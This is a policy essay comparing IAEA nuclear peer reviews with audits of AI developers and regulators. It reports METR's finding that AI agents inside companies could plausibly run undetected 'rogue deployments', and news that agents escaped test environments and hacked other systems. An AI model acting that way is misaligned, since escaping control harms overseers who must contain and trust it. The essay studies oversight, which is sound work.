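The suggestion on periodic safety reviews probably came closest to the cause of the accident. The plant's original permit assumed a tsunami of at most 3.1 metres. TEPCO raised the design height after a voluntary study in 2002, and in 2006 NISA asked operators to reassess the hazard. On 7 February 2011, NISA approved another ten years of operation for unit 1. TEPCO had still not finished the reassessment when the tsunami struck. According to the IAEA, the operator and regulator did not rigorously consider new information about earthquakes and tsunamis, and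 this may have been partly because operators had no duty to submit the periodic reviews. The 2007 team had also noticed this gap, and suggested that the reviews give a comprehensive picture of each plant's safety and that operators report all the conclusions to NISA. However, the reviews did not re-examine external hazards, and the team did not specifically ask for this to change.

### The missions after the accident

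Within three years of the accident, Japan made changes that the peer review had not brought about. It replaced NISA with the NRA in September 2012 and moved nuclear regulation out of METI. New rules in 2013 required plants to prepare for severe accidents and larger tsunamis. From December 2013, operators also had to send the regulator a comprehensive evaluation of each plant's safety.

Inspection rules took longer to change. Claims Journal (2016) reported that when an IRRS team reviewed Japan's new regulator in January 2016, the rules still prevented inspectors from moving freely around nuclear sites. The team urged the government to amend the law, and its leader, Philippe Jamet, said that "inspectors should be allowed to go where they want". Jamet, who was a French regulatory commissioner by 2016, had given the IAEA's closing remarks at the 2007 mission, which had asked for the same thing.

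This time Japan acted on many of the 2016 recommendations and suggestions, as an 18-member team found in 2020 on a follow-up mission that Japan had invited. Nuclear Engineering International listed a new inspection programme with increased powers among the regulator's achievements. Inspectors could now make unannounced visits at any time, which the IAEA had first recommended more than 12 years earlier. The team also called for further measures on radiation protection for workers and on transport safety, which Japan had added to the scope.

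The next full mission, in January and February 2026, brought 18 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff. The team praised the regulator's leadership and open decision-making, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *令和７年度原子力規制委員会年次報告の概要*, a summary of its annual report. It also said the regulator's joint meetings with operators to review emergency drills could be a model for other countries. It advised the regulator to apply the graded approach consistently and to improve the documentation and use of its management system. On staffing, which had already been a weakness of NISA, the team advised planning over several years to keep enough experts and said the government could help by giving the regulator more flexibility in hiring.

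People who want lighter regulation can also draw on the authority of peer review findings. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF) has described a package of 12 proposals on nuclear regulation and linked the IRRS mission to its call for a graded approach. The same package recommends longer intervals between periodic inspections where risk assessments support them, which may be sensible.

A whistleblower tip, rather than a peer review, brought to light a scandal that broke just before the 2026 IRRS mission. The Nuclear Regulation Authority received the tip, about Hamaoka plant owner Chubu Electric, in February 2025 and questioned the company from May onwards. On 5 January 2026 Chubu disclosed improper conduct in how it had determined the earthquake motion that the plant must withstand. On 14 January the regulator decided to order the company to submit a report, and it stopped reviewing the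 applications for units 3 and 4. It had the legal power to do both. The IRRS team arrived on 26 January.

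## What would carry over to AI developers and regulators

In writing on AI governance, the IAEA's peer reviews get much less attention than its safeguards, and OSART and IRRS hardly appear by name.

### Who has looked at the safety side

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions, or domestic safety regulation. The review's main text mentions neither OSART nor IRRS, probably because they are international services that can only advise. Works on international institutions draw on the IAEA largely as a model for monitoring and verification, while works on domestic safety draw on national regulators with legal powers, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

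A few works come closer, including Cha's *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (2024), which draws on the IAEA's nuclear safety practices to consider how states should regulate AI. Hatz counts Cha among those who want to borrow functions from the IAEA, but also among those who warn that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes the IAEA's visits to assess safety culture, in which reviewers read procedures and ask staff how they think about risk. The paper calls for similar audits of AI developers, but these would be compulsory, under a treaty that would also let national AI safety institutes pause the development of a model.

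The third work, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), cites the peer review mechanism of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which does not include plant visits. The report offers it as one of several models for a United Nations platform on AI, which could gradually impose obligations on states through conventions. Both proposals attach an advisory practice to something stronger.

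### Which objections reach peer review

OpenAI suggested an IAEA-like body for AI in 2023, and critics responded within weeks. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) pointed out that nuclear weapons need special materials, which leave traces that inspectors can measure. They concluded that safeguards-style verification would not work for AI, which is mostly software and much harder to contain. This is a good objection to safeguards for AI, but it hardly applies to peer review, because an invited team doesn't have to find the facility. Afina and Lewis preferred a system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, with "robust auditing requirements".

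*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) focuses more on enforcement. The IAEA found that Iran had broken its obligations, but it could only report this to the UN Security Council, and in 2018 the United States withdrew from the deal that eventually followed. Peer review has no violations to punish, so such cases aren't directly relevant to it. Wasil's broader point, that international arrangements last only while governments support them, does apply, perhaps more strongly to a voluntary review than to a treaty, because a host that loses interest can stop requesting reviews.

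In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage favours a body that would audit AI systems at the largest data centres against minimum standards, but admits that such a body would not settle what to do about a party that rejects the rules.

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that states will act together only if they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. This objection applies to both of the IAEA's roles, but less to peer review, because reviewers can agree that a company should investigate its accidents and rehearse for emergencies without agreeing on whether AI could destroy the world. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises another objection to the model, that private companies dominate AI. This is a bigger problem for peer review, because the obvious reviewers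 work for the host's competitors.

### Reviews that developers already accept

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, already does something similar to peer review. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. For Anthropic's later report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted text and reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March.

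METR's reviews are blunter than the IAEA's. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, among other things, and thought the results provided little information about the overall level of risk.

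METR then assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An OSART team would not give an overall verdict like this.

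Outsiders can check some of these reviews better than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is more limited because the Anthropic report it examined relied heavily on internal evidence that was only summarised, and METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave out the details.

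Redaction became a bigger problem in the autumn. In October, METR saw examples, missing from the public version, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR also judged in November that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Readers could see METR's conclusions, which they cannot do when a host keeps an OSART report restricted, but they had to take much of what METR concluded on trust.

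METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports mostly test a written argument, while OSART reviewers also watch people work. METR also has no agreed standard to cite, unlike OSART reviewers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more systematic audits that would examine the whole company, including how it uses AI internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions. The first of its four levels of assurance corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A peer review can't rule out serious deception either, because it assumes a reasonably honest host. This matters less for a peer review, which is mainly for a host that wants to improve, than for an audit, which is for outsiders who need to know whether to trust a company.

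### A standard to cite

AI has no equivalent of the IAEA safety standards, and developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each written their own safety framework. Model tests can't yet take the place of shared standards. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science in which changing the prompt can significantly alter a model's results. They also quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that its tests cannot certify that a system is safe.

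OSART teams mainly review how people run the plant. Leadership, training, learning from past events and emergency preparedness have counterparts at an AI developer, and Scholefield and colleagues note that other high-risk industries have more established standards for auditing governance and security than for auditing models. An AI standard could start with these areas. Reviewers might not have to wait for that standard, since OSART teams could once rely on proven international practice instead.

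For now, Brundage and colleagues would judge a company against its own policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practice. The company's policies alone are a weak test, because they are easy to follow if they require little.

### Reviewers who are not rivals

A Korean reactor operator can speak frankly to a Dutch one because they don't compete for customers, but the leading AI developers sell to the same customers around the world. If a safety manager from Google reviewed OpenAI, OpenAI would have good reason to hide anything useful to a competitor.

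The obvious substitutes are independent evaluators, government institutes, academics and former employees. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and auditing, in either direction. These rules make sense for an audit. But OSART reviewers are persuasive because they still do the host's job at their own plants, and the rules would exclude their equivalents in AI. A team of outsiders would be more independent but would know less about running an AI company. There are also too few outsiders, and the same proposal lists expanding the auditing profession quickly without losing quality among its most urgent challenges.

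The IAEA's practice of picking the review team even when the host pays would be fairly easy to copy. AI developers usually grant access through individual contracts, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. An intermediary that chose the reviewers and set standard terms would reduce that influence.

### Trade secrets and security

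OSART does not cover security. A review of an AI developer could hardly leave it out, because safety depends partly on protecting the model from thieves, who can strip out its safeguards.

Secrecy between companies looks manageable. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, noting that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. Four competing developers have already given METR access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). They took part even though the result was unlikely to flatter them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

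Secrecy between countries is a bigger obstacle. Scholefield and colleagues report that when a test needs deep access and security clearance, a government institute may be able to run it only on models from its own jurisdiction. A wholly foreign team like OSART's is therefore unlikely to get deep access to the most advanced American or Chinese models. It might still review how the developer handles incidents and plans for emergencies, since that requires far less access to secret information.

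### A regulator behind the advice

A nuclear regulator can order a plant to follow an OSART team's advice. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, has no federal regulator with comparable powers over them. A developer there could ignore a review team's advice and risk little more than its reputation.

Brundage and colleagues suggest other ways to put pressure on developers. Governments could require audits before they buy AI systems, and could require developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to ask questions. These incentives could help, but no insurer can order a company to change how it trains a model. Even Japan's government took years to act on the IAEA's advice about inspections, and a company under commercial pressure has less reason to follow such advice.

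### Speed

An OSART review takes 24 to 36 months from the preparatory meeting to the follow-up, or 30 to 42 from the formal request.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. By February 2026 it had added Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, all of which METR (2026) has tested. That is a new top model about every three months, not counting smaller models. At this rate Anthropic would release eight to twelve more between the preparatory meeting and the follow-up, so the model in use when the reviewers arrived would be long out of date when they returned to grade the company's response.

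AI reviews can be much faster. The *Frontier Risk Report* covered four companies over a one-month window. But METR's October 2026 review still appeared about three months after the date it assessed, or roughly one release later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They would reserve periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and add an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover the rest.

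This is probably the best answer to the problem of speed, and it suits peer review, which has always been better at examining organisations than machines. Its drawback is that part of the benefit of a nuclear mission comes from the long preparation, when the host examines itself. There are also changes that no visit would catch. Brundage gives the example of a company that quietly turns off a safety feature because it slows automated research, and thinks some dangerous changes might take only hours or even seconds.

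### Reviewing the regulators

The IRRS model fits AI regulators and government institutes rather better than the OSART model fits developers.

| Condition | Reviewing a developer | Reviewing a regulator or institute |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Possible first for governance and security | None yet, but the IAEA's requirements for regulators could be adapted |
| Reviewers | Peers are commercial rivals | Peers are officials, though some of their governments are rivals |
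| Secrets | Models and training methods | Fewer, unless the team sees company data |
| Power behind the advice | Varies by country | Government or parliament |
| Speed | New models every few months | Laws and budgets change over years |

The main difficulty is that there is not yet much to review. Scholefield and colleagues list AI safety institutes or similar bodies set up by Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Most of these bodies test models and do research but don't license or punish developers, so much of an IRRS review would not apply to them.

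An IRRS mission's opening questions would still be useful, especially whether the body under review is independent of those who promote the industry. The US government set up its AI safety institute inside the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The 2007 IRRS mission to Japan was too lenient about a similar conflict.

In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes jointly evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, but neither institute was reviewing the other. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an international agreement would need institutes to accept one another's test results, and the World Internet Conference wants major economies to do the same in high-risk areas. A government that accepts a foreign result needs some reason to believe that the foreign institute is competent. An IRRS-style review could provide that reason,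 which gives institutes a practical motive to host one.

### From advice to enforcement

Governments have begun to build outside review into policy, but their plans vary widely in force. Britain's is the weakest so far. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand – humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Compact is still a proposal. If governments agree to it, the independent checks could be peer reviews, and a voluntary service might be easier to negotiate than an inspectorate.

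The American arrangement has gone further, although it too is voluntary. Companies signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors should check, whereas in nuclear peer review the standards are set before the reviewers are chosen. They are also hiring the auditors themselves, with no equivalent of the IAEA to pick the team.

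Only the EU has real enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing.

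The European Commission could back an AI peer review in Europe the way a nuclear regulator backs OSART, provided it received the reports. It is also an obvious candidate to undergo an IRRS-style review, like the peer reviews that EU law already requires for national nuclear regulators.
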